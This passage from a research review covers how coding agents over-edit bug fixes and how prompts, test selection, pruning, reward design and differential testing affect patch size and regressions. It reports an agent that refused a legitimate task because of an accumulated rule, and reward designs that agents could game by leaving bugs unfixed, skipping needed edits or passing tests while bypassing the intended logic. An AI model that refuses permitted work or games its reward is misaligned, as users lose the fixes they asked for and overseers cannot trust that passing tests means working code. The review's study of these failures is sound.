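That 1.7% is higher than Llama's 0.6%, but Liu and colleagues used a looser standard. They relied on Semgrep alone for security and counted risky patterns as well as actual vulnerabilities. A single rule about how programs build file paths produced 38% of the findings. In one example, GitHub Copilot wrote code that runs a fixed command through a shell, which is dangerous only if somebody later lets outside text into that command. The study doesn't separate bug fixes from other commits and has no comparison with commits by people.

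There is stronger evidence that some of these mistakes become real vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, covering May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them critical or high. The project traces each published fix back to the commit that created the flaw, looks for an AI tool's signature there, and has language models check the link. It can miss many vulnerabilities, because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned came with a fix to trace, and many developers leave no sign that they used AI. The count also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code it covers.

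In benchmarks of new code, agents write code that works far more often than code that is also secure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six agents to write it again, at three sizes from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Depending on the agent, the code passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests in only 25.1%.

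*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks. The agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks but the security tests on 28%.

These figures don't mean that three quarters of agents' bug fixes are insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose places where earlier developers had already gone wrong, and their agents had to write between dozens and thousands of lines. A typical bug fix changes a few lines and leaves most of the existing protections in place. The benchmarks still show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security, even for recent models. Agents' pull requests about security also have weaknesses, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that path traversal and injection flaws were among the most frequent.

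Sun and colleagues suggest that insecure code elsewhere in a project could lead a model to introduce a vulnerability when fixing a bug. They removed code from real C and C++ projects and asked five recent models to rewrite it. Each task had two versions, which differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. The share of secure answers averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure. There were only 20 pairs of tasks, and in a separate experiment with web applications the drop was only 3.4 points. But each model did worse with the less secure code in both experiments it took part in.

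If a neighbouring function for receipts already opens any path it receives, an agent fixing `read_invoice` may copy that approach because it looks like the project's convention. Matching the surrounding code is normally good practice in a bug fix and makes the patch easier to review, but when Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing style, the agents copied more vulnerabilities. Warning them about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

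The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When the researchers asked them to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases.

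## Instructions, test maps and pruning while the agent works

A developer who can't retrain a model can change what the agent reads before it starts, what it checks before it submits, and what stays in the patch afterwards. The easiest of these changes is to add a sentence to the prompt.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

Zhu and colleagues tested such a sentence on their 400 short functions with planted faults. They compared two prompts that ended with a request to fix and complete the function. The only difference was that the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

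The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50, by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the repairs added 26.6% less cognitive complexity. The effect held when the researchers reworded the prompt or sampled several answers. Smaller open-weight models responded similarly.

The models that over-edited most also improved most. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed because it had little to cut. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5's excess was more than twice that of Opus 4.7 without it, so a developer who wants small patches may gain more by switching models than by rewording the prompt.

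The higher pass rate fits the idea that extra code gives a model more chances to break a function that was nearly right. Zhu and colleagues think the sentence leads the model to treat the existing code as evidence of what the user wants rather than a draft to improve. The sentence may also offset the word "complete" in the request.

The known fixes in this benchmark are all tiny, so the result doesn't show how the sentence affects fixes for bugs that need longer changes. For the customer with an age of −59, an agent that took the sentence literally would choose the one-line guard over the ten-line fix.

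### Why such prompts seem to do little in a repository

Luo and colleagues conclude that asking for a minimal patch barely affects patch size in real repositories, because leaderboard systems with this instruction exceeded the developers' patch size by about as much as systems without it. Systems with only a hint to keep changes small produced the smallest patches, about 50% larger than the developers'.

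This doesn't contradict the result on single functions, because Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same task with and without the sentence, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems. Some developers may have added the instruction because their system was writing bloated patches. If so, the instruction could have shrunk every one of those patches and the averages would still look the same.

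The two studies also counted different things. A leaderboard patch can include new test files, and an agent asked to keep the original code has no reason to leave them out. Agents also edit files in place instead of printing whole functions, so there is probably less surplus code for such an instruction to remove.

A fair test would run the same agent on the same repository bugs with and without the instruction. Goel and colleagues planned a similar test and wrote a prompt telling agents to save a checkpoint before an exploratory edit and restore it if the idea failed. They postponed the experiment after finding that debugging steps leave almost no code in the final patch.

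Prompts can shrink an existing patch. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the finished patches of four systems and asked for shorter versions. SWE-agent's patches went from 691% larger than the developers' to 42% larger, and OpenHands' from 127% to 8%. But each system lost 29 to 44 of the tasks it had resolved, or 8% to 15%. Claude saw the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but no test results, so it had to guess which lines the fix didn't need.

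### Rule files and failures that return

Developers put instructions that should apply to every request in a rule file, such as `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads at the start of each session. These files tend to grow without a plan, as somebody adds a rule each time an agent makes a mistake. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed one such collection of rules for six weeks to see whether the mistakes came back.

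The setting is one person's repository of plain-text documents and small scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three agent tools edited daily. This is quite different from bug fixing. The log lists 118 failures. After the fix, the same kind of failure happened again in 39 cases and didn't in eight. For the other 71, either less than a week had passed or the records gave no evidence.

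Outdated documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, although audits on a single day found 35 of them. Each new automatic check stopped one form of the problem, but another form appeared within nine days. Agents caused these errors by changing one file without updating others that described it, which can easily happen in a bug fix too.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures. For each one, agents got the original task in a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and in a second copy with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks:

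- In three of them, the old failure didn't occur in any run, with or without the fix.
- In the fourth, the agent had to add a new instruction file and update the documents that state how many such files exist. Without a check, it left wrong numbers behind in all three runs. With a check that blocked the commit and listed the wrong lines, it corrected them in both of the runs it completed.

The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also replayed a case where an agent had greatly overestimated how long a task would take. It overestimated in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it.

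These results are weak evidence at best, because each condition had only three runs and only one of the four completed tasks tested whether the model still needed a written rule. But they fit the finding that a preservation sentence did almost nothing for Opus 4.7. A rule written for one model may be useless for the next, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting which model prompted each rule and replaying the failure after an upgrade. The 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and would have cost about $3.55.

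Without such checks, rules accumulate. The rule text in this repository grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, and after its owner cut it by a third, it started growing again. Rules can also stop agents from doing necessary work. One rule required agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. Because the replays used the real date, Sonnet 5.5 refused one of the five tasks in all six runs. A rule about preserving code could cause a similar problem if an agent took it as a reason not to change the key check that its own fix had made unsafe.

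The check in the replays worked because a script can count files. Unneeded edits are harder for a script to count, but the project's tests can reveal some of the harmful ones if the agent runs the right tests.

### Linking code to the tests it might break

After each edit, an agent can run the whole test suite, which may take too long, or only the tests next to the file it changed, which misses code elsewhere that depends on that file. Regression test selection is the established practice of picking out the tests that a change could break. It normally happens after a developer has submitted the change. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that does it for an agent before submission:

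1. The tool reads every Python file without running it and records which functions and classes it contains, what it imports and which functions call which.
2. It links tests to code, mainly by name, so that `test_dates.py` belongs to `dates.py`. If no name matches exactly, it shortens the test file's name until something does, and it uses the folder structure to choose between candidates.
3. It scores how likely each test is to notice a change in a given piece of code.
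4. It writes the result to a text file that lists the related test files for each source file.

The agent gets this map and 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair whatever fails. It needs only a text search and the usual test runner.

The score for each link is

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

where the weight depends on the kind of link and the confidence on how far the tool trusts it. With the default settings, this gives:

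| How the test relates to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests that code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| It depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| It reaches the code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| It imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The tool treats scores of at least 0.8 as high priority and those from 0.5 as medium, and selects up to 50 tests.

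Suppose the agent has just added the check for empty text to `parse_date`. A test of the access keys doesn't call `parse_date` directly, but it calls the key check, which does, so the test scores 0.66 and gets on the list. If that test tries a key with a blank expiry date, the agent learns that its fix has opened a security hole. The map can't help the agent find the hole if no test tries such a key. The tool also misses calls that Python resolves only while the program is running.

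### Did the test map reduce regressions?

Alonso and colleagues tried the map on the first 100 tasks of the 500-task version of SWE-bench. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and gave it 15 minutes per task. They compared the map with an ordinary prompt and with generic test-first instructions, which told the agent to write tests before the fix but not which existing tests were at risk.

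| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise the third row, in which the share of broken tests falls by 70% with the map and rises by more than half with the test-first instructions. But the share of patches that broke something rose slightly. They attribute this to the smaller number of patches, and argue that a patch that breaks 322 tests is far worse than one that breaks a single test. That is reasonable, but it means that a few very bad patches can decide the result.

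The agent broke 155 tests with the map and 562 with the ordinary prompt, a difference of 407. Two tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of those 407 tests, or 96%. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the ordinary prompt led to a patch that broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the map submitted no patch. Without these two tasks, the share of broken tests is 1.81% with the ordinary prompt and 1.74% with the map.

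The harm from test-first instructions is just as concentrated. Three Django tasks, in which the patch broke every test, account for 603 of the 799 failures. In two of the three, the agent with the ordinary prompt had submitted nothing that could break. Without all five tasks, the rates are 1.84% for the ordinary prompt, 1.59% for the test-first instructions and 1.74% for the map. Removing the worst cases was bound to lower all three rates, but it also removes most of the difference between them.

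When all 352 tests of a task fail together, the most likely cause is a single mistake that stops the code from loading. An agent would notice that mistake if it ran almost any test before submitting, so the map may have helped here mainly by getting the agent to run any tests at all.

Alonso and colleagues explain the test-first result differently. They think the long instructions took up space that a small model needed for the code, and that the agents attempted more ambitious fixes in more files. They warn that larger models may not react this way. In a separate experiment, an agent tuned the tool, and the biggest gain in resolve rate came from cutting the instructions from 107 lines to 20. This is some support for keeping instructions short.

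In every arm, all the patches that broke existing tests also failed to fix their bugs, so a developer would have rejected them anyway. The experiment therefore can't show whether a test map catches the more dangerous patches, which fix the bug but quietly break something else.

The map had a modest downside, as the agent resolved two fewer tasks and left 12 more without a patch, which the researchers interpret as caution where the map indicated risk. When they ran 25 tasks with a different model and harness, the map raised the number of resolved tasks from six to eight, and no patch broke a test with or without it. Choosing tests by their links to the changed code is still sensible, but these experiments are weak evidence that it prevents regressions.

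### Stopping early and asking for a self-audit

The remaining option is to remove surplus code from a patch that already works. The tests used to score a benchmark aren't available in ordinary use, so Goel and colleagues tried three methods that don't use them.

The first is to stop the agent as soon as all of its own tests pass. Of 6,728 successful runs, 4,860 reached that point, and in 62% of those the agent kept editing. When the researchers replayed these runs up to that point and graded the patch, it contained only 2% fewer code units than the final patch. Most of the later edits only changed tests, documentation or configuration, or cancelled each other out. Most of the unneeded code was already in the fix when the tests first passed.

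The second method was a self-audit. The researchers showed a model the issue and its own finished patch, then asked it to justify each block of changes and drop any it couldn't justify. Where the original model was unavailable, a closely related model did the audit.

The third method, pruning, uses tests instead of the model's judgement. A script reverts the agent's changes one code unit at a time, running the tests after each. If the tests pass, the unit stays reverted, but the script never reverts the last remaining unit. Pruning needs one test run per unit, whereas an audit needs only another request to the model.

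| Method | Patches | Code units removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first passing run | 3,031 | 2.0% | – | – | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 9.0% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Prune with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 19.7% | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Prune with the agent's and the existing tests | 2,495 | 17.1% | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

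Precision is the share of removed units that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed. Both use the strengthened oracle, which also counts a unit as needed if it matches untested behaviour of the developers' fix. Each method ran on a different set of patches, so small differences between the rows mean little.

In the self-audit, models missed about two thirds of the surplus, but they were fairly good at recognizing untested code that somebody might want. Among units that the task tests don't need, they dropped 40.5% of those that made a change the developers hadn't made and 14.7% of those that matched the developers' fix. Running a test suite that exercises neither kind of unit can't distinguish between them.

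### Why pruning deletes code that the fix needs

Pruning found nearly twice as much of the surplus as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. The 89.1% in the table makes pruning look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches have only one code unit, which the script never removes. Of the other 1,027 patches, about 272, or roughly a quarter, stopped resolving the task.

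The method also applies to only a minority of patches. The researchers couldn't extract a test command that runs on its own for 3,777 of the 6,724 patches in this experiment, and the agent's tests didn't pass reliably on the finished patch for another 450.

Pruning goes wrong because it treats untested code as unneeded. The project's existing tests are especially poor at protecting a fix because they pass while the bug is still there. When the researchers pruned with those tests alone, the script removed 1,220 units, of which 951 were needed. In the `parse_date` patch, the old tests would let the script delete the check for empty text, the one unit that fixes the bug.

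The agent's own tests protect only the parts of the fix they cover. If the user also wanted missing dates to return `None` but the agent tested only `parse_date("")`, the script would delete the type guard that handles missing dates.

An agent's tests can also protect unneeded code. For example, if an agent adds a debug log and then tests the log's wording, the log looks necessary. In a simulation over all the patches, agent-written tests kept 22.7% of the unneeded units in place.

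The search procedure itself works well. When Goel and colleagues let the script use the strengthened oracle, it removed 99.5% of the unneeded units without breaking any patch. But that oracle relies on the developers' own fix, so it isn't available for an unfixed bug. Combining the two practical methods, by removing only the units that both the self-audit and the tests flagged as unneeded, gave a precision of 67.7%, hardly better than the audit alone, and found only 27.1% of the unneeded units.

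To keep the fix, anyone who prunes anyway needs a test for it before the script runs. If the agent has edited the key check to reject blank expiry dates and no test covers a key with a blank date, the script will revert that edit and the check will accept those keys again.

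## Training models to make smaller fixes

Prompts and pruning leave the model unchanged, but a developer who can retrain it can try to change how it edits by default, usually with one of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, such as known repairs. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the better one more likely than the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

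### What a test-only reward teaches

The usual reward for coding agents depends only on tests. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), for example, a patch gets 1 if it passes all the task tests and 0 otherwise. The agent's `parse_date` patch would get 1, so training gives the model no reason to leave out the debug log. It may also encourage the model to rewrite a function if that is easier than finding the fault.

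In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models to repair code in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. When the reward depended only on whether the repair was correct, the models fixed more bugs as training went on but also changed more of each program, until the number of edited lines exceeded 60% of the original program's length.

One test function should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The faulty version rounds halves the wrong way, and changing two lines fixes it. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function, but its version still rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

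### A reward that subtracts excess edits

Zhu and colleagues, who measured over-editing on 400 short functions, also tried to train it away. They used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and 4,141 programs with one to ten planted faults each. They compared four ways of training it:

- supervised fine-tuning on the exact reversal of the faults
- supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs, using the three smallest passing edits out of eight attempts
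- preference optimisation, with the smallest passing edit as the better answer and the largest as the worse one
- reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per program.

The reward for reinforcement learning was

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails or isn't valid code.

In the earlier example, where `return age > 18` should use `>=`, three possible answers would score as follows:

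| Answer | Passes the tests | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the comparison | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Correct it and add a check for a missing age | Yes | 0.48 | −0.38 |
| Leave the line as it is | No | – | −0.20 |

Any correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a wrong one, so in this case the model would score higher by leaving the bug in place than by fixing it and adding the check. This scoring probably did little harm in this experiment, because the programs were longer than one line and most passing repairs had a much smaller excess.

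The researchers tested the trained models on the 14 types of fault used in training and on 20 new types. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exact reversals | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
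| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained on exact reversals seems to have learned to undo the particular faults it had seen. It made very few unnecessary changes when fixing new faults, but that result covers only the minority of programs it still repaired. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of correct and small repairs, and was the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability.

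The table has no untrained model for comparison, but Zhu and colleagues included one when they repeated the experiment with exactly one fault per program. In that version, reinforcement learning cut the average excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged (74.5% before, 75.3% after). Preference optimisation cut the excess further, to 0.013, but only 64.0% of its repairs passed.

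Zhu and colleagues also changed the reward to see which part mattered. With a reward for correctness only, 73.5% of repairs passed and the excess was 0.189, nearly four times that of the full reward. With a reward for small edits only, 77.5% passed and the excess was 0.070. They attribute the success of this second reward, which ignores correctness, to their data, in which the correct program is always a few tokens away from the faulty one. On real bugs, a model could maximize this reward by changing nothing.

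Reinforcement learning also worked when the researchers froze the model and trained only a small add-on. They take this as a sign that minimal editing is a preference the model can pick up easily, rather than a new coding skill.

The trained models also made smaller fixes to real bugs in another language. On bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, the 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 35.3 tokens per successful repair, down from 51.9 before training. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 40.3 to 34.5. Both models fixed almost as many bugs as before, but they fixed only 7.0% and 14.5% of the bugs, respectively, and the test included only bugs confined to a single method. The result is therefore weak evidence about harder bugs, where a good fix may need to be long.

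### Keeping correctness ahead of size

Ke and colleagues designed a reward that never ranks a wrong repair above a correct one:

reward = 1 − β × p, if the repair is correct

reward = 0, if it is wrong.

Here p lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that change more lines than the other correct attempts at the same bug. The constant β, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 0.05 in the best Python setting, so every correct repair received a reward of at least 0.95. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a bug were correct, so that the model would learn to fix the bug before learning to make the fix smaller.

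The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. A repair counts as small if it passes and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Reward | Python, passed | Python, small | Verilog, passed | Verilog, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

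Training on correctness alone made small repairs rarer in both languages, and adding the edit penalty reversed this without reducing the number of correct repairs. The near-perfect Verilog result may overstate how well the method works, because the test programs came from the same dataset as the training programs and language models inserted the bugs in both.

The penalty's strength seems to matter more than the 80% threshold. When Ke and colleagues removed the threshold, the Python results hardly changed (90.7% passed and 81.7% were small). When they raised β to 0.25, the pass rate fell to 88.8% and the share of small repairs fell too.

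Training reduced the share of Python bugs that the 3-billion-parameter model fixed in at least one of ten attempts from 86.5% to 81.1%. Its single attempts became far better, so the model was more reliable but less varied. The loss of variety matters to anyone who generates several patches and picks the best.

A third design, from *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), multiplies a score for how similar the edited function is to the original by a score for how well it builds and passes its tests, so a tiny edit that breaks the program scores low. The researchers took changes from real pull requests in Rust projects and asked each model to apply them to its own functions and to functions written by other models. Four open-weight models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 14%. This may matter for agents, which mostly edit code that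 somebody else wrote.

Asking for the smallest possible edit in the prompt didn't reliably help. Training with the combined reward halved the edits of Olmo3 7B, which edited the most of the five models tested. Its pass rate rose on code written by every other model, but not on its own.

### Teaching a model which code to copy

Two other methods rely on example repairs. *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaPatcher, which divides the work between two models. The first marks lines likely to be faulty, and the second uses those marks to repair the program. The training data pairs each of about 50,000 failed answers to programming problems with a later, correct answer by the same programmer. The last training step uses preference optimisation to favour correct repairs with few changes over wrong repairs with many.

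With CodeLlama as both models, AdaPatcher fixed 32.0% of the test programs and preserved 57.2% of lines, compared with 28.1% and 51.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The preference step contributed almost nothing, since AdaPatcher fixed 32.1% and preserved 56.8% without it. One likely reason is that the better answer in each pair was both smaller and correct, so the model could learn to prefer correct code regardless of size.

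Preserving lines of code does not necessarily preserve behaviour, as AdaPatcher's regressions show. In 17.0% of cases, it broke a test that the faulty program had passed, compared with 14.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. But when GPT-4o wrote the repairs using the trained CodeLlama model's marks showing where to look, the rate was 12.8%, down from 34.7% when GPT-4o worked alone. The marks seem to have helped GPT-4o more than the preference step helped CodeLlama.

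*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes how supervised fine-tuning weights tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the example answer the same weight. PAFT lines up the faulty program with its fix and doubles the weight of the tokens that appear in both, so training penalizes the model more for failing to copy code that should stay. The training set had only 1,535 pairs, for problems ranging from introductory exercises to programming contests.

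In one Defects4J bug, a loop stops at the first option it should skip, and the fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model fixed the bug but also added a check for missing text, much like the type guard in `parse_date`. The model trained with PAFT only replaced `break` with `continue`.

The table compares methods on Defects4J, all but the first applied to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The edit sizes cover only repairs that passed.

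| Method | Attempts that passed | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Prompt asking for a minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |

PAFT also changes the order of the training examples and trains the model on the text of the prompt, so the extra weight doesn't explain the whole gain. With those other changes in place, doubling the weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111.2 characters to 80.7. Quadrupling it instead gave a pass rate of 8.2% and an average edit of 106.9 characters. Yang and colleagues think that at that weight the model learned to copy at the expense of learning to repair.

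PAFT's success casts some doubt on the finding that supervised training fails on new faults. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on 14 mechanical kinds of fault, whereas PAFT's training pairs contained a much wider mix of mistakes. The earlier failure may have been due more to the narrow data than to supervised training itself.

### A second model that shortens the patch

All these methods retrain the model that writes the fix, which is impractical for an agent built on a large commercial model. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten finished patches. In their tool, RECAP, this "refiner" takes the issue, the relevant code and the patch, and returns a revised patch. The main version uses Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters.

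The refiner needed examples of long patches with shorter equivalents. Luo and colleagues assembled 5,540 from three sources:

- 1,227 pairs of correct solutions from AdaPatcher's data, in which one solution preserves more of the original code
- 533 commits that mix a bug fix with other work, each paired with the fix alone
- 3,780 examples based on SWE-bench's training tasks, which don't overlap with its test tasks.

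For most of the third group, a language model either padded a concise developer patch or wrote a long patch from scratch. The padding included needless helper functions, case-by-case checks and renamed variables. In 328 examples, the input was the developers' concise patch itself, so that the refiner would learn to leave a good patch unchanged.

The researchers trained the refiner in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and ending with preference optimisation. They then ran it on patches that four systems had written for the 500-task version of SWE-bench. They measured patch size as the average number of added and deleted lines beyond those in the developer's patch.

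| System | Resolved before → after | Fixes broken | Failures repaired | Size before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 → 258 | 27 | 31 | +18% → −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 → 357 | 19 | 43 | +691% → +25% |
| Moatless | 354 → 350 | 28 | 24 | +133% → +5% |
| OpenHands | 359 → 363 | 19 | 23 | +127% → −3% |

The totals don't show that the refiner broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had resolved their tasks, or about 7%, because it also repaired 121 that had failed. A developer whose patch already works gains nothing from those repairs but still risks ending up with a broken patch. In another mode, RECAP tests the shorter patch and restores the original if the shorter one fails. That mode broke nothing and resolved 23 to 42 more tasks per system, but it relied on the benchmark's tests, which nobody has for a new bug.

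Other methods lost far more. Atomizer, which separates the different purposes of a commit, lost between 160 and 217 resolved tasks per system. AdaPatcher lost 50 to 89, and PRepair, the method of Ke and colleagues, lost 49 to 102. The last two had a harder task because they had to write a new fix without access to the existing patch, and they were designed for single functions. The comparison shows that they are poor substitutes for a refiner, but not that edit-aware rewards would fail if used to train a capable agent.

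Supervised fine-tuning alone made the refiner worse than no training. Patches from the fine-tuned version resolved an average of 276 tasks, compared with 293 for the untrained model and 332 for the model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Fine-tuning had taught the model to shorten patches but not which lines the fix needed. Luo and colleagues say preference optimisation taught it to cut less. Their explanation is incomplete, because the rejected examples in that stage were larger than the developers' patches, and it isn't obvious why those would teach a model to cut less.

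### What an edit penalty might teach by mistake

RECAP's training data may discourage regression tests. The short SWE-bench patches that the refiner learns to imitate contain none, so it could learn to treat new tests as padding. The size figures also count edits to tests, so deleting a useful test would look like an improvement. Any reward that penalizes an agent for every line it adds would have the same problem.

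A penalty could also favour symptom fixes. For the customer with an age of −59, both the one-line guard and the ten-line fix pass a test of the profile page. Ke and colleagues' reward would score the guard higher because it is smaller. Zhu and colleagues' reward compares each repair with a known fix, but if that were the ten-line fix, the guard would have a negative excess and still earn more than the known fix. Their planted faults mostly avoid this problem because undoing such a fault is nearly always the smallest repair, but the correct fix for a real bug may not be the smallest. An agent trained this way might also skip the edit that makes the key check reject blank expiry dates, since no task test requires it.

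Another risk is that the model learns not to act. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that agents given reports of already-fixed bugs still edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Prompts that described leaving the code alone as a success reduced these edits without hurting results in tests on genuine bugs. But in another experiment where the code did need a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit in only 18.7% of cases with the most effective of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 mini in only 6.4%. Such an effect could be harder to notice and undo if it came from a penalty in training rather than a prompt.

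A better penalty would ignore tests and documentation and penalize only code that the fix doesn't need. Goel and colleagues' strengthened oracle could help identify that code. It relies on the developers' own fix, which is available during training because the tasks come from bugs that developers have already solved. The main obstacle would be the amount of computation, since each attempt would need a test run for every unit, plus the behavioural probes. Goel and colleagues mention training agents to write smaller patches only as a possibility.

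### Training agents on whole repositories

Researchers train repository-level agents to avoid regressions that tests can detect. The reward in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* requires every PASS_TO_PASS test to pass, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of those tests gets no reward. It also penalizes long replies, tool errors and rejected commands, but not sprawling patches that pass the tests.

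A single score of 0 or 1 also gives a nearly correct patch the same reward as a useless one, which slows learning. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) gives partial credit for the tests a patch passes, with more weight on tests that few attempts pass. It also scores the repository at intermediate points, so a useful step earns credit even if a later one causes a regression. This should help an agent learn from difficult tasks, but it may do less to discourage regressions. Nearly every attempt passes most of the old tests, so those tests carry little weight, and breaking one would lower the agent's reward less than it does under all-or-nothing scoring.

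The closest thing to training models to limit the scope of a fix is teaching them which files to leave alone. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) uses supervised examples that include irrelevant files, where the correct answer is "No changes needed". This could discourage an agent from editing unrelated files, but not from making extra changes, such as adding a type guard, in the right file. The training also leaves documentation out of the list of files the model should select, so a model could learn to skip documentation that a fix has made wrong.

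Model developers give only partial accounts of what they reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, says that an agent gets full marks only if it passes both the tests for the bug and the regression tests. Other rules encourage "standardized, efficient, and clean engineering behavior". GenProg's deletions bypassed the intended logic and still passed every available test, so the report goes too far when it says that requiring all the tests to pass prevents such tricks.

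OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles on side effects and judgement, but these don't specify what reward a coding agent gets for a patch with an unrequested edit. Results from finished models don't show this either. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 caused fewer regressions on BOBA-Bench than Claude Opus 4.8, but this could be because Anthropic trained the newer model against regressions or because it understands code better.

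## Checking a patch before it is merged

Even a well-trained agent with clear instructions can submit a patch that changes more than the reported bug requires, so somebody has to check the patch before merging it. The easiest check is to run the project's own tests, preferably all of them, since Wang and colleagues found that whole test suites catch some regressions that the tests selected by SWE-bench miss. A reviewer can also compare the patched program's behaviour with the old one's to find changes that no test covers.

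### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports every difference. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, so a computer can generate thousands of inputs.

Suppose the shop charges $3.99 for delivery but delivers free if an order is above $50. A customer complains that an order of exactly $50 should qualify too. The agent fixes this by rounding the order to whole dollars:

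```diff
 def delivery_fee(cents):
-    if cents > 5000:
+    if round(cents / 100) >= 50:
         return 0
     return 399
```

Tests with orders of $20, $50 and $80 all pass. Running both versions on a few more amounts exposes a problem:

| Order | Old fee | New fee | Did the customer ask for this change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $3.99 | $3.99 | – |
| $49.49 | $3.99 | $3.99 | – |
| $49.80 | $3.99 | Free | No |
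| $50.00 | $3.99 | Free | Yes |
| $80.00 | Free | Free | – |

Every order from $49.50 to $49.99 now gets free delivery, so the patch changes the fee for 51 amounts when the customer asked about one. A tool that tried 2,000 random amounts up to $1,000 would have only about a 63% chance of testing any of the 50 amounts that changed by mistake.

It is more efficient to aim the tests at the code that changed. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, present a tool that does this for pull requests in Python projects:

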